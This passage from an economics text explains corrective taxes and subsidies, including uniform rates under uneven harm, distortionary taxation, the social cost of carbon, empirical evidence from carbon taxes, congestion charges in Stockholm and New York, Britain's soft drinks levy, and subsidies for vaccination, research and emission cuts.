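Most industries lie between one firm and very many, so the correction is usually smaller than this. The regulator still needs to know how far the price exceeds the firm's marginal cost, and firms have little reason to disclose that. If the government can deal with the monopoly separately, for instance by opening the market to competitors, it can use the simple rule and charge £16.

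### When harm differs from person to person

A litre of petrol does more harm in an old car with a poor exhaust filter than in a new one, but both drivers pay the same fuel tax. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best single rate for such cases. If each person's demand depends only on the price, the rate is a weighted average of the harms:

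t = (h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here hᵢ is the harm per litre from group i, and sᵢ is how many litres that group gives up when the price rises by a penny. The formula comes from comparing the gains and losses from a small increase in the tax. Each litre that group i gives up spares outsiders harm worth hᵢ. The driver loses a benefit worth t more than the fuel cost to produce, because the driver was willing to pay that cost plus the tax. Raising the tax is worthwhile until the gains and losses, added up across all the groups, are equal.

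Suppose old cars do 50p of harm per litre and new cars 10p. If a one-penny rise in the tax cuts fuel use by 3 million litres among old cars and 1 million among new ones, the best tax is (50 × 3 + 10 × 1) ÷ 4 = 40p. If the cuts are instead 1 million litres among old cars and 3 million among new ones, the best tax is 20p. The total amount of fuel each group burns doesn't enter the formula, because the tax does good only through the litres each group gives up.

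If production costs per litre are constant and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the loss from group i is ½sᵢ(hᵢ − t)². In the first case, the loss is £38 million with no tax and £6 million with the 40p tax, so a single rate achieves 84% of the gain from separate rates. In the second case, the losses are £14 million and £6 million, and the single rate, which falls mainly on drivers who do little harm, achieves only 57%.

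Congestion complicates the average because when some people drive less, the emptier road attracts others. Diamond showed that the rate should be lower if the people who do the most harm tend to ignore the price but dislike congestion. The best tax can even be zero when everyone harms everyone else.

*Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of MIT teaching notes, goes through Diamond's example of two drivers. The first driver responds strongly to the price, while the second mostly wants to avoid the first and so drives more when the first drives less. At the untaxed price, a unit of driving by the first costs the second 0.1, and a unit by the second costs the first about 0.33.

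At first, each unit of tax makes the first driver cut back by 0.5, which saves the second driver 0.05. The second driver then drives 0.15 more, which costs the first 0.05. The gain and the loss cancel, so no tax, however small, makes the pair better off.

In *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, the law professor Victor Fleischer (2015) raised uneven harm as a general objection to these taxes. He argued that a uniform tax is easy to design only if we assume that everyone's next unit does the same harm. That assumption is reasonable for carbon, since a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, but false for sugar, alcohol or guns, where most users do little harm and a few do a great deal. Fleischer concluded that Pigovian taxes are likely to be the best instrument only when the harm resembles global pollution, or when officials can easily observe differences in harm and sort people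 by them, as with congestion charges.

One reply is that Diamond's formula already accounts for the problem. If all the harms are positive and demand depends only on the price, the best uniform rate is above zero and does better than no tax. But such a tax may still achieve very little, and the reply doesn't show that it does better than other kinds of regulation, which is the comparison Fleischer makes.

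Jacobsen and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, R² gives the share of the possible welfare gain that a policy achieves. To calculate R², researchers plot the harm from each product against whatever the policy taxes and fit a line. R² is the share of the variation in harm that the line explains. The welfare gain is measured relative to a flat charge on every product, because R² measures variation around the average. The conditions include a competitive market, a fixed harm per unit of each product, and no tendency for close substitutes to have similar errors in their tax rates.

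The researchers applied this to cars. Fuel-economy rules in effect charge a model for the petrol it uses per mile, but its lifetime emissions also depend on how far people drive it before scrapping it, which varies a great deal between models with the same rating. R² was 0.29, and the researchers concluded that such rules achieve only a quarter to a third of what a policy also based on lifetime mileage could.

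Uneven harm hardly mattered in two other cases. The older American laboratory test for fuel economy gave noisy ratings, but a policy based on them would still achieve more than 95% of the gain. Ignoring regional differences in the emissions from running a refrigerator also reduced the gain only slightly. Fleischer is right that uneven harm can ruin a uniform tax, but unevenness alone doesn't show that the tax will fail.

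A petrol tax is a poor way to charge for exhaust pollutants. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that even the best uniform tax removes less than a third of the welfare loss. Drivers of dirtier cars respond more to fuel prices, which raises the best rate under Diamond's formula, but emissions per gallon differ too much between cars for any single rate to work well. The tax works much better for carbon dioxide, because every gallon of petrol releases about the same amount. The regulator can therefore improve a poor tax by charging for something closer to the harm, such as measured emissions instead of fuel, or rush-hour driving instead of all driving.

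### When other taxes already exist

Governments also tax things that do no harm, such as work. An income tax makes an extra hour of work less rewarding, so people work less than they would without it. Economists call such a tax distortionary. A lump-sum tax, which takes the same amount whatever a person does, has no such effect.

The marginal cost of public funds measures this. If raising another £1 costs taxpayers £1.30, counting the work they no longer find worth doing, it is 1.3. Agnar Sandmo showed in 1975 how it changes the tax on a polluting good. With m for the marginal cost of public funds, his result has roughly this form:

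tax on the polluting good = (1 − 1/m)·R + (1/m)·H

H is the marginal external harm. R reflects only the need for revenue, and is larger for goods that people keep buying when the price rises. If m is 1, the tax equals H. As m rises, H gets less weight and R gets more. Taxes on clean goods also include a revenue term, but H appears only in the tax on the polluting good. In Sandmo's model, there is therefore no reason to tax cars or subsidise buses to reduce petrol fumes once petrol itself is taxed at the right rate.

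McKitrick (2024), in *Second-Best Optimal Emission Pricing*, complains that textbooks and policymakers largely ignore this correction. It can be large. In an example from Jacobs and de Mooij (2015), *Pigou meets Mirrlees*, a tonne of carbon does $33 of harm, but a marginal cost of public funds of 1.3 reduces the tax to about $25.

Lans Bovenberg and Ruud de Mooij made the best-known case for a lower rate in 1994. People work in order to buy things, and a tax on polluting goods makes their wages buy less, so it discourages work much as an income tax does. This counts against the "double dividend" that many people had hoped for from a pollution tax, which was that it would improve the environment and also bring in money to cut harmful taxes on work.

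Suppose the government raises the pollution tax and uses the money to cut the income tax. Some buyers switch to clean goods, so the pollution tax raises less than it otherwise would, and the income tax cut is too small to make up for the higher prices. Real wages fall slightly and people work a little less. Lowering the pollution tax has the opposite effect. At the Pigovian rate, the benefit of the last unit of pollution equals its harm, so society loses almost nothing by lowering the tax slightly and allowing a little more pollution. It gains from the extra work, so the best rate is below marginal harm.

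Don Fullerton (1997), in a comment on *Environmental levies and distortionary taxation*, objected to how people read this result. Bovenberg and de Mooij set the tax on clean goods at zero in their model, so their pollution tax is the difference between the rates on dirty and clean goods. Fullerton pointed out that an income tax is equivalent to a uniform tax on all goods, and that the government could just as well use the uniform tax.

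Suppose two goods each cost £1 to make, and one is clean while the other does 20p of harm. With no income tax, the clean good is taxed at 10p and the dirty one at 28p, so wages of £100 buy 90.9 units of the clean good or 78.1 of the dirty one. Wages would buy the same amounts if the government instead took 9.1% of them, left the clean good untaxed and charged 16.4p on the dirty one. The tax on the dirty good is above the harm in the first system and below it in the second, although people face identical choices. Bovenberg and de Mooij showed that when the government needs revenue, the difference between the taxes on the two goods should be smaller than the harm.

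Metcalf (2000), in *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation*, found that, under reasonable assumptions, a greater need for revenue lowers the best pollution tax even while environmental quality improves. Whether the best tax is above or below marginal harm also depends on how economists convert harm into money. *Environmental and Distortionary Taxes*, a 2001 comment on this literature, values income by what it is worth to society when the government uses it efficiently, and on that definition the best tax is higher than the marginal harm.

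In later work with Bas Jacobs, De Mooij rejected the correction itself. The earlier models assumed that everyone is identical, but then the government could charge everyone the same lump sum and would have no reason to tax work. Governments tax income because some people earn much more than others and officials can't see who has the greater ability to earn.

Jacobs and de Mooij therefore let people differ in earning ability. A well-designed income tax in their model still discourages work, but it also makes incomes more equal, and the government raises it until the next increase would do as much damage as good. The marginal cost of public funds is then 1, so the correction disappears and the carbon tax in their example returns to $33. If a government redistributes more than its own values justify, the marginal cost of public funds is above 1 and the pollution tax should be lower than the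 harm, while too little redistribution calls for a higher tax.

Louis Kaplow reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Optimal Control of Externalities in the Presence of Income Taxation* (2010). He showed that in a basic model the simple rule needs no adjustment for work or inequality. If the government adjusts the income tax at the same time, setting all taxes on goods equal to their marginal harm can make everyone better off. Jacobs and de Mooij object that this requires an income tax the government can adjust at every level of income, and that it fails if people's taste for the taxed goods depends on how much they work.

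In their model, the best tax can still differ from marginal harm for some reasons. One study they cite found that people tend to use petrol along with leisure, so a petrol tax above the harm would encourage work. When the income tax has a single flat rate and poorer people spend a larger share of their money on a polluting good, a tax below the harm may be best. Both adjustments depend on who buys the good and what they do with it, so an income tax is not by itself a reason to cut the pollution tax.

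## Measuring the harm and the effect of real taxes

Every formula for the tax rate includes the marginal external harm. Markets don't put a price on this harm, so it has to be estimated. Economists have put the most work into estimating it for carbon dioxide. Their estimate, called the social cost of carbon, is the monetary value of the present and future harm to the world from emitting one more tonne of the gas.

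### The social cost of carbon

In its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided its calculation into four steps: emissions, warming, damage and discounting.

The calculation begins with a forecast of the world that the extra tonne will affect. The EPA used a large set of possible paths for population, income and emissions up to 2300. The same rise in temperature does more damage when there are more people and more property.

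A climate model called FaIR then estimates warming from emissions. Analysts run it once with the forecast emissions and again with an extra pulse of carbon dioxide in a single year. The difference in temperature between the two runs is the warming that the pulse causes.

The EPA estimated the damage from warming with three methods and averaged the results. The first adds up losses such as heat deaths, poorer harvests and flooded coasts for regions within countries, and the second does the same for whole countries. The third fits a curve to published estimates of the total loss at different temperatures.

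Most of this damage lies far in the future, so the last step converts it into a value today. If the extra tonne does damage D(t) after t years and r is the discount rate,

social cost of carbon = D(0) + D(1)/(1 + r) + D(2)/(1 + r)² + …

Analysts repeat the calculation many times with different assumptions about growth, climate and damage. Some runs include unlikely outcomes that would do enormous harm, and the very high costs in these runs raise the average.

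### How far the discount rate moves the result

The EPA took its discount rates from a formula that the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = ρ + η·g

Here ρ is how much less we count people's welfare for each year it lies in the future, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 0.2%, η is 1.24 and g is 1.5%, r is about 2.1%. The EPA chose values of ρ and η that gave starting rates of 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, in line with interest rates in financial markets.

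The table shows the present value of $1,000 of damage a century away at a constant discount rate, next to the EPA's estimates per tonne from *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

| Discount rate | $1,000 of damage in 100 years, valued today | Tonne emitted in 2020 | Tonne emitted in 2030 | Tonne emitted in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $85 | $120 | $140 | $200 |
| 2% | $138 | $190 | $230 | $310 |
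| 1.5% | $226 | $340 | $380 | $480 |

The EPA's central estimate of the damage from a metric ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 is $190. Lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5% nearly triples the estimated damage. The estimates are higher for later emissions because the planet will already be warmer and the economy larger.

Earlier official figures were much lower. According to *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024), the Biden administration used $51 from 2021, with a discount rate of 3%. The first Trump administration used an earlier method that gave $1 to $7 at rates between 3% and 7%, and it counted only damage inside the United States. At 7%, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth little more than $1 today.

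The EPA's rates also fall over time, because nobody knows what interest rates will be in the distant future. Suppose the rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $370 today at 1% and $52 at 3%, or $211 on average. A constant rate of 1.6% would give the same value, so the uncertainty lowers the effective rate below the 2% average.

Part of the disagreement about the rate is ethical. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, set ρ at 0.1%, on the view that people born later matter as much as people alive now. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the resulting discount rate was far below the returns people demand on investments. He argued that if other investments pay more, society could help future people more cheaply by making those first.

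Economists also disagree about the size of the damage. In 2022, Rennert and colleagues, whose model was one of three the EPA used, estimated $185 a tonne, with a 90% range from $44 to $413. In 2024, Moore and colleagues combined published estimates with a survey of experts and got an average of $283. That same year, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated more than $1,000 by studying how output responds to global temperature. Most earlier work used each country's own temperature, which is less closely linked to storms and other extremes.

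The EPA's estimate probably understates the damage it is meant to measure. Its models leave out some kinds of harm because the data are too poor, which has the same effect as valuing those harms at zero.

### The official American figure in 2026

The United States has no federal carbon tax, but its agencies used the social cost of carbon to judge whether rules such as fuel-economy standards were worth their cost. President Trump withdrew the shared federal estimates in January 2025. Under a White House memo issued that May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), agencies no longer have a uniform estimate. They should consider emissions only as far as the law plainly requires, and should generally count only effects within the country. Even when they have to count tonnes of emissions, they should not put a money value on them.

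Clark's reason is uncertainty about future growth, technology, the discount rate, and even whether emissions are changing the climate. But uncertainty alone is a weak argument for leaving the harm out. In the competitive market of the previous section, any tax below twice the right rate did better than no tax. By the same reasoning, a tax of $120 a tonne would still do some good as long as the true harm was more than $60. The memo's legal objections, and its choice to ignore harm abroad, need separate answers.

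In February 2026 the EPA also repealed its "endangerment finding", the 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* reported that the repeal would take effect on April 20 and that California and several environmental groups planned to challenge it in court. The EPA expects ending the vehicle limits to save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from August 2026, puts the cost to Americans at more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

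### Choosing a target instead

In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971), William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed a way to tax pollution without measuring its harm. They doubted that regulators could estimate marginal harm well enough to follow Pigou's rule, so they suggested that a government choose an acceptable level of pollution, set a charge, and adjust the charge until pollution meets the target.

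Suppose a city wants two firms to clean up 30 tonnes of waste between them. Each extra tonne costs the first firm £2 more to clean up than the last, and the second firm £4 more. The city knows neither figure. It starts with a charge of £30 a tonne, and the firms clean up 15 and 7.5 tonnes. That is too little, so the city raises the charge to £40, and they clean up 20 and 10.

At that point, cleaning up one more tonne costs each firm £40, so shifting work from one to the other would save nothing. The total cost is £600. Ordering each firm to clean up 15 tonnes would have met the same target at a total cost of £675. Baumol and Oates proved that a uniform charge meets any such target at the lowest possible cost, provided that firms try to keep their costs down.

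The city cannot use this method to find out whether 30 tonnes is the right target. The method also takes time, and a firm that buys equipment to suit a £30 charge may regret it when the charge rises to £40. But the city only has to measure pollution, which is usually much easier than measuring harm.

Some economists now favour this approach for carbon. *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, a post by the Center on Global Energy Policy, suggests that losing the official figure may even help future American climate policy. In 2020, Noah Kaufman and colleagues worked backwards from a target of net-zero American emissions by 2050 and found that meeting it would require a carbon price of $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025, alongside other policies. Their price depends much less on the discount rate or on damage centuries away, because the target already sets how much warming to accept. The British government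 has used a target to value carbon in its policy appraisals since 2009.

### What carbon taxes have done

Emissions may fall after a new tax because of a recession or cheaper gas rather than the tax, so researchers need a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the tax.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of such comparisons. It combines 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 schemes, which include permit markets as well as taxes. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions, by 5% to 21%. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowers the estimated range to 4% to 15%.

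*Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (Green, 2021), an earlier review of 37 studies, found cuts of generally 0% to 2% a year. Because these cuts are annual, they can't be compared directly with the newer review's larger figures. A cut of 1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a decade, which is well inside the newer review's range.

Neither review shows what a high price would do, since most schemes charged much less than current estimates of the harm. The meta-analysis also came too early to cover the recent steep rise in carbon prices, as *Carbon pricing works* notes. That piece comes from PIK, the institute where several of the meta-analysis's authors work.

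Sweden has charged one of the highest carbon prices. Its tax began in 1991 at about $30 a tonne and had reached roughly $125 by 2020, about two thirds of the EPA's central estimate for that year. Julius Andersson studied its effect on transport in *Carbon Taxes and CO₂ Emissions* (2019) using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places chosen to closely follow the taxed place before the tax begins. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

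Denmark had the largest weight in Andersson's mix of comparison countries, followed by Belgium and New Zealand. From 1990 to 2005, Swedish transport emissions were on average about 11% lower than those of the mix. Sweden had also begun to charge value-added tax on petrol in 1990, and Andersson attributed about 6 of the 11 percentage points to the carbon tax. Drivers reacted about three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to an equal change in the price of petrol, so forecasts based on ordinary price changes may underestimate the effect of a carbon tax.

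Sweden is a single case, so Andersson checked the result by pretending that each of the other countries had introduced the tax, and none of them showed as clear a gap. The study covers only transport, and Swedish industry paid a lower rate for many years, so we can infer little about factories from the result.

British Columbia, in western Canada, introduced a carbon tax in 2008 at C$10 a tonne and raised it to C$30 by 2012. Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers reviewed the early research in 2015 and reported that emissions were 5% to 15% lower than they would have been without the tax. Many of the estimates came from models rather than comparisons with other places. Felix Pretis's *Does a Carbon Tax Reduce CO₂ Emissions?* (2022) compared the province with the others and found a fall of about 5% in transport emissions but no clear change in the province's total. Emissions vary a good deal from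 year to year, so Pretis could have missed a modest fall in the total.

Canada's federal government extended carbon pricing to the rest of the country in 2019, with a fuel charge in provinces that had no adequate scheme. By 2024 the federal charge and British Columbia's tax were both C$80 a tonne (about US$56), roughly a quarter of the EPA's estimate for 2025. Both ended on April 1, 2025. Most households were getting money back through rebates, but the opposition had campaigned for years to "axe the tax", and Mark Carney cut the federal charge to zero on his first day as prime minister. British Columbia dropped its tax once the federal government no longer required one. Large industrial emitters still pay a carbon price.

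Sweden's carbon tax has lasted more than three decades at a high rate, while British Columbia's ended after almost 17 years at a lower one. Drivers in British Columbia saw the charge every time they bought petrol, but few voters were weighing studies of its effect on emissions, so its modest results can't explain why it ended.

### Stockholm's trial

Road charges are easier to evaluate than carbon taxes because traffic responds within days. Stockholm tested a road charge from January to July 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed a boundary around the inner city, with a maximum of 60 kronor a day.

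Jonas Eliasson and colleagues reported in 2009 that traffic across the ring fell by about 22% from the year before. Because they compared Stockholm with its own past, other changes could have contributed. But the city had expanded its bus service several months before the trial without noticeably reducing car traffic. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended, and it fell again when the charge returned for good in August 2007. Another cause is unlikely to have followed the same pattern.

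The planners wanted 10% to 15% fewer cars at rush hour, so the charge was closer to Baumol and Oates's method than to Pigou's. We therefore cannot tell from the traffic figures whether the rate matched the harm. In a separate study, Eliasson estimated that the benefits would repay the cost of building the system in about four years.

Public support for the charge also rose, from 36% of residents before it began to 66% a year later, according to Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*. In a referendum after the trial, a narrow majority in the city voted to keep the charge.

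### New York's charge

New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on January 5, 2025. Car drivers pay $9 a day from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends, and a quarter of that at other times. Instead of the daily toll, taxi passengers pay an extra $0.75 per trip and ride-hailing passengers pay an extra $1.50.

Average weekday speeds in the zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour, or 18%, in the first two months. Traffic also moved faster than before in most other cities that winter, so the toll did not cause the whole increase. Cook and colleagues used Google Maps data to compare New York with a synthetic control made from Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore, and estimated that the toll had raised speeds by 15%.

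The newer version of their study, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2026), finds a gain of 11% over a longer period: 15% in the first four months and 10% after that. The drop is consistent with some drivers coming back once they learned that the roads were faster.

Economists had been unsure whether drivers avoiding the toll might cause new jams outside the zone. Cook and colleagues sorted roads by the share of their drivers who also used streets in the zone. Speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where at least 80% did, such as the Lincoln Tunnel. They still rose by 1% to 1.5% on highways and main roads where at most 20% did. The 2025 version of the paper had estimated 16% and 4% for these two groups, so early estimates of a new toll's effects can be much too optimistic.

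The small gains outside the zone matter more than the large ones inside it, because so many more people share them. Draft figures that Cook and colleagues presented in 2025 show this for an average day, with an hour of a driver's time valued at $40:

| | Trips that pay the toll | Trips that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Time saved in total | 12,780 hours | 89,930 hours |
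| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Drivers' gain after tolls | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

Drivers who pay the toll lose as a group, because they pay an average of $7.90 to save less than three minutes, which would be worth it only to someone who valued an hour at $169 or more. Everyone else gains, and their gains exceed the toll payers' losses even before the city spends the revenue. This result depends on adding up millions of 12-second savings, each too small for a driver to notice and some too small to measure reliably.

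We can also use these numbers to roughly check the rate. Spangler (2026) reported in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* that the transit authority counted 21 million fewer vehicles in the first ten months than in the past, a fall of 11%, or about 70,000 vehicles a day. Dividing the hours saved by this number suggests that each vehicle that stayed away saved other drivers about an hour and a half, worth almost $60. The hours saved and the vehicle count come from different sources and periods, but even if the result were five times too high, the harm would still exceed the $9 toll.

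The toll is also not proportional to the harm that different vehicles cause. A taxi trip probably adds about as much to congestion as a private car trip but pays a twelfth of the daytime toll. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this is unfair and makes the scheme less effective, because private cars are only a minority of the traffic in the zone.

One hope for the toll was cleaner air. The New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) used a year of measurements and a control site on the Van Wyck Expressway, where planners expected no change in traffic. It found no significant effect on pollution in the zone or in the neighbourhoods where people had feared more lorries. Traffic produces only about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions, so 10% less traffic in one district can't change pollution much.

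An earlier Cornell University study, which Spangler also describes, found a 22% fall in the daily peaks of particle pollution. That is hard to believe, because all the city's traffic accounts for 14% of emissions. The results were better in Stockholm, where Emilia Simeonova and colleagues (2021) compared the city with others in Sweden and found that pollution fell by 5% to 15% and young children had fewer asthma attacks. Traffic fell about twice as much there, and cars were dirtier in 2006.

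Ambulance response times seem to have improved too. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) compared places on either side of the zone's boundary, because a new rule about which hospital ambulances must use had distorted simpler comparisons. They conclude that most assessments of such tolls miss this benefit. Cook and colleagues detected no effect on shop and restaurant spending or on the number of people visiting the zone. All of their estimates assume that, apart from the toll, nothing affected New York's traffic in 2025 that didn't also affect traffic in the other cities.

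The toll has survived so far, but its future depends on the courts. The state governor paused it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start at $15, and revived it that November at $9. The federal government withdrew its approval in February 2025. In March 2026 a judge called that decision "arbitrary and capricious" but did not forbid further attempts to end the toll, according to 6sqft's *Congestion pricing lives on after federal judge rules Trump's effort to end program unlawful* (2026). An appeals court rejected a challenge from two suburban counties in July, as Uebelacker (2026) reported in *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*. The federal government has appealed against the March ruling and now argues that an agency may simply change its mind about an approval, according to Colon (2026) in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King In Latest Bid to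 End Congestion Pricing*. If the toll survives, it will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

### Britain's levy on soft drinks

The United Kingdom has taxed sugary soft drinks since April 2018. Manufacturers and importers originally paid 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24p a litre on those with 8 grams or more. They paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams.

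A tax that matched the harm would probably charge for each gram of sugar. The levy charged 18p on a litre with 51 grams and nothing on a litre with 49 grams, so removing two grams saved the manufacturer 9p a gram. On a litre with 106 grams, typical of ordinary cola, it charged only about 0.23p a gram, and removing a few grams saved nothing.

The government announced the levy two years in advance, hoping that companies would change their recipes, and they did. Peter Scarborough and colleagues (2020) found that by February 2019, 15% of the drinks on sale in British supermarkets contained more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, compared with an expected 49% if earlier trends had continued.

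David Pell and colleagues (2021) compared household soft drink purchases a year after the levy began with the trend before its announcement. They used toiletry purchases as a control for changes in shopping habits unrelated to drinks. The volume of soft drinks households bought matched the earlier trend, but the drinks contained about 10% less sugar, a reduction of 30 grams per household per week. The data covered only drinks that people took home.

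The effect on health is less certain. Nina Rogers and colleagues (2023) found that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 8% lower than expected from its earlier trend, but found no such change in boys of that age or in children aged 4 and 5. The study had no untaxed comparison group, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the result.

It is also unclear how much of the harm is an externality, because the person who drinks the sugar bears most of it. Other people mainly pay for medical care, through taxes and insurance. Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky (2019) put this cost at about 0.85 cents an ounce in the United States, or roughly 22p a litre. That is close to the levy's higher rate, but only by chance, since British ministers did not calculate the rate from the harm, and medical care costs more in America. The three economists would add a charge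 for harm that people do to themselves through ignorance or weak self-control, which goes beyond Pigou's argument.

The levy has faced much less opposition than Canada's fuel charge, perhaps because manufacturers avoided it on so many drinks by changing the recipes. The government began raising the rates with inflation in April 2025. That November it announced that from 2028 the levy will start at 4.5 grams and will also cover milk-based drinks, which had been exempt.

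## Subsidising actions that benefit others

Carbon taxes, road tolls and sugar levies charge people for harm. By the same reasoning, people should be paid for actions that help others, such as putting up a street lamp.

### Deriving the subsidy

Vaccination is the usual example, since a vaccinated person is less likely to infect anyone else. Let Q be the number of people in a town who get vaccinated, B(Q) their own total benefit, E(Q) the total benefit to others and C(Q) the cost. Social welfare is

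W(Q) = B(Q) + E(Q) − C(Q)

and it is highest where

B′(Q*) + E′(Q*) = C′(Q*)

If the vaccine sells at cost and the government pays s towards each dose, people keep coming until

B′(Q) = C′(Q) − s

As with the tax, the two conditions agree only if s equals E′(Q*), the marginal external benefit at the best quantity.

Suppose a town has 1,000 people and a vaccination costs £30. The Qth most willing person values being vaccinated at £(50 − 0.05Q), and their vaccination is worth £(25 − 0.025Q) to others. The benefit to others falls as Q rises because fewer unprotected people are left to infect.

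Without a subsidy, 400 people get vaccinated. The next person values the vaccine at just under the £30 it costs and declines it, although the vaccination would be worth another £15 to the rest of the town. Social welfare is highest at 600 vaccinations, where the marginal external benefit is £10, so the subsidy should be £10. It raises social welfare by ½ × 200 × £15 = £1,500. If the government instead set the subsidy at £15, the marginal external benefit at 400 vaccinations, 700 people would get vaccinated and the gain would be £375 smaller.

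The £10 subsidy costs the government £6,000, of which £4,000 goes to people who would have come anyway. That £4,000 is only a transfer, but the government still has to raise the full £6,000. If the marginal cost of public funds is 1.3, raising it costs the rest of the economy a further £1,800, which is more than the subsidy gains. A subsidy of about £4 would still be worthwhile. A tax on harm, by contrast, brings in revenue.

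Real epidemics are less regular than this example. Once enough people are immune for outbreaks to die out, another vaccination gives others almost no extra protection, but just below that level it may protect them a great deal.

### What research is worth to other firms

Pigou ranked research and invention first among activities that benefit outsiders. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) estimated this benefit in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001.

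A firm's research affects other firms in two ways. Other firms working on similar technology can learn from it, but the firm does not collect this gain to society, so it has an incentive to do too little research. The research may also take customers from competitors. The firm counts those sales as a gain, although much of the money has only moved from one company to another, so it also has an incentive to do too much.

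To separate the two, the economists measured how close firms were in technology, based on the kinds of patents they held, and how closely they competed, based on the industries they sold in. Firms in a promising field may all do well at once without learning from one another, so the economists also used changes in tax rules that made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

They estimated a private return to research of about 21% a year and a social return of about 55%. Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* and estimated a private return of about 14% and a social return of about 58%.

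We can use these figures to estimate a subsidy rate. Suppose firms and society both need a return of 21% to justify the cost, and the private return stays at 21/55 of the social return as research expands. At the best level of research, the social return is 21% and the private return is 8%. Firms will do that much research if they pay 38% of the cost, so the subsidy should be 62%. The same calculation with the newer figures gives a subsidy of 76%. Both rates are only a guide, because the ratio may not hold as firms move to less promising projects.

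A single subsidy rate for all firms also has the weakness Diamond analysed for taxes. Bloom and colleagues found that research by small firms benefits others less than research by large firms, because small firms tend to work in technological niches. Yet many governments give small firms more generous research tax credits.

### Paying firms to do less harm

A government can also subsidise a polluter for polluting less. If t is the rate per tonne, e is the firm's emissions and b is a baseline, meaning the amount the firm is assumed to emit without the policy, then

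tax bill = t·e

subsidy received = t·(b − e) = t·b − t·e

Under either policy, emitting one more tonne costs the firm t, so a firm that stays in business cuts its emissions by the same amount. The policies differ by a fixed sum, t·b, which doesn't affect how much a working factory cuts its emissions but can determine whether a factory opens or closes. Hua and colleagues cite Barrie Nault's 1996 work on when taxes and subsidies are interchangeable.

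Suppose a factory emits 10 tonnes, each tonne does £20 of harm, and cleaning up q tonnes costs £2q². The baseline is 10 tonnes.

| | No policy | Tax of £20 a tonne | Subsidy of £20 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 10 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Profit before the policy | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Cost of cleaning up | £0 | £50 | £50 |
| Tax or subsidy | £0 | −£100 | +£100 |
| Final profit | £100 | −£50 | £150 |

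Under the tax the factory closes, as it should, because its £100 profit is less than the £50 cost of cleaning up plus the £100 of remaining harm. Under the subsidy it stays open. A factory that would otherwise lose £30 a year makes £20 with the subsidy, so investors will build it if new factories qualify. An industry's total emissions can therefore rise even though every factory in it emits less, as Baumol and Oates pointed out in *The Theory of Environmental Policy*. In this example, total emissions rise if the number of factories more than doubles.

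The government could prevent this by paying only the existing owners and continuing to pay them if they close, but few taxpayers would accept that.

Setting the baseline is also a problem, because nobody can observe what a firm would have emitted without the subsidy. If the regulator uses last year's emissions as the baseline, each extra tonne the firm emitted last year earns it £20 in every later year. A vaccination subsidy needs no such estimate, since officials can count doses.

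### The plants that made more waste gas

Both problems arose in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme under which projects in developing countries earned credits for cutting greenhouse gases. Polluters in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own targets.

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) explain in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, because the offset scheme treated it as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that produced 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant could therefore earn 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant by destroying the waste gas.

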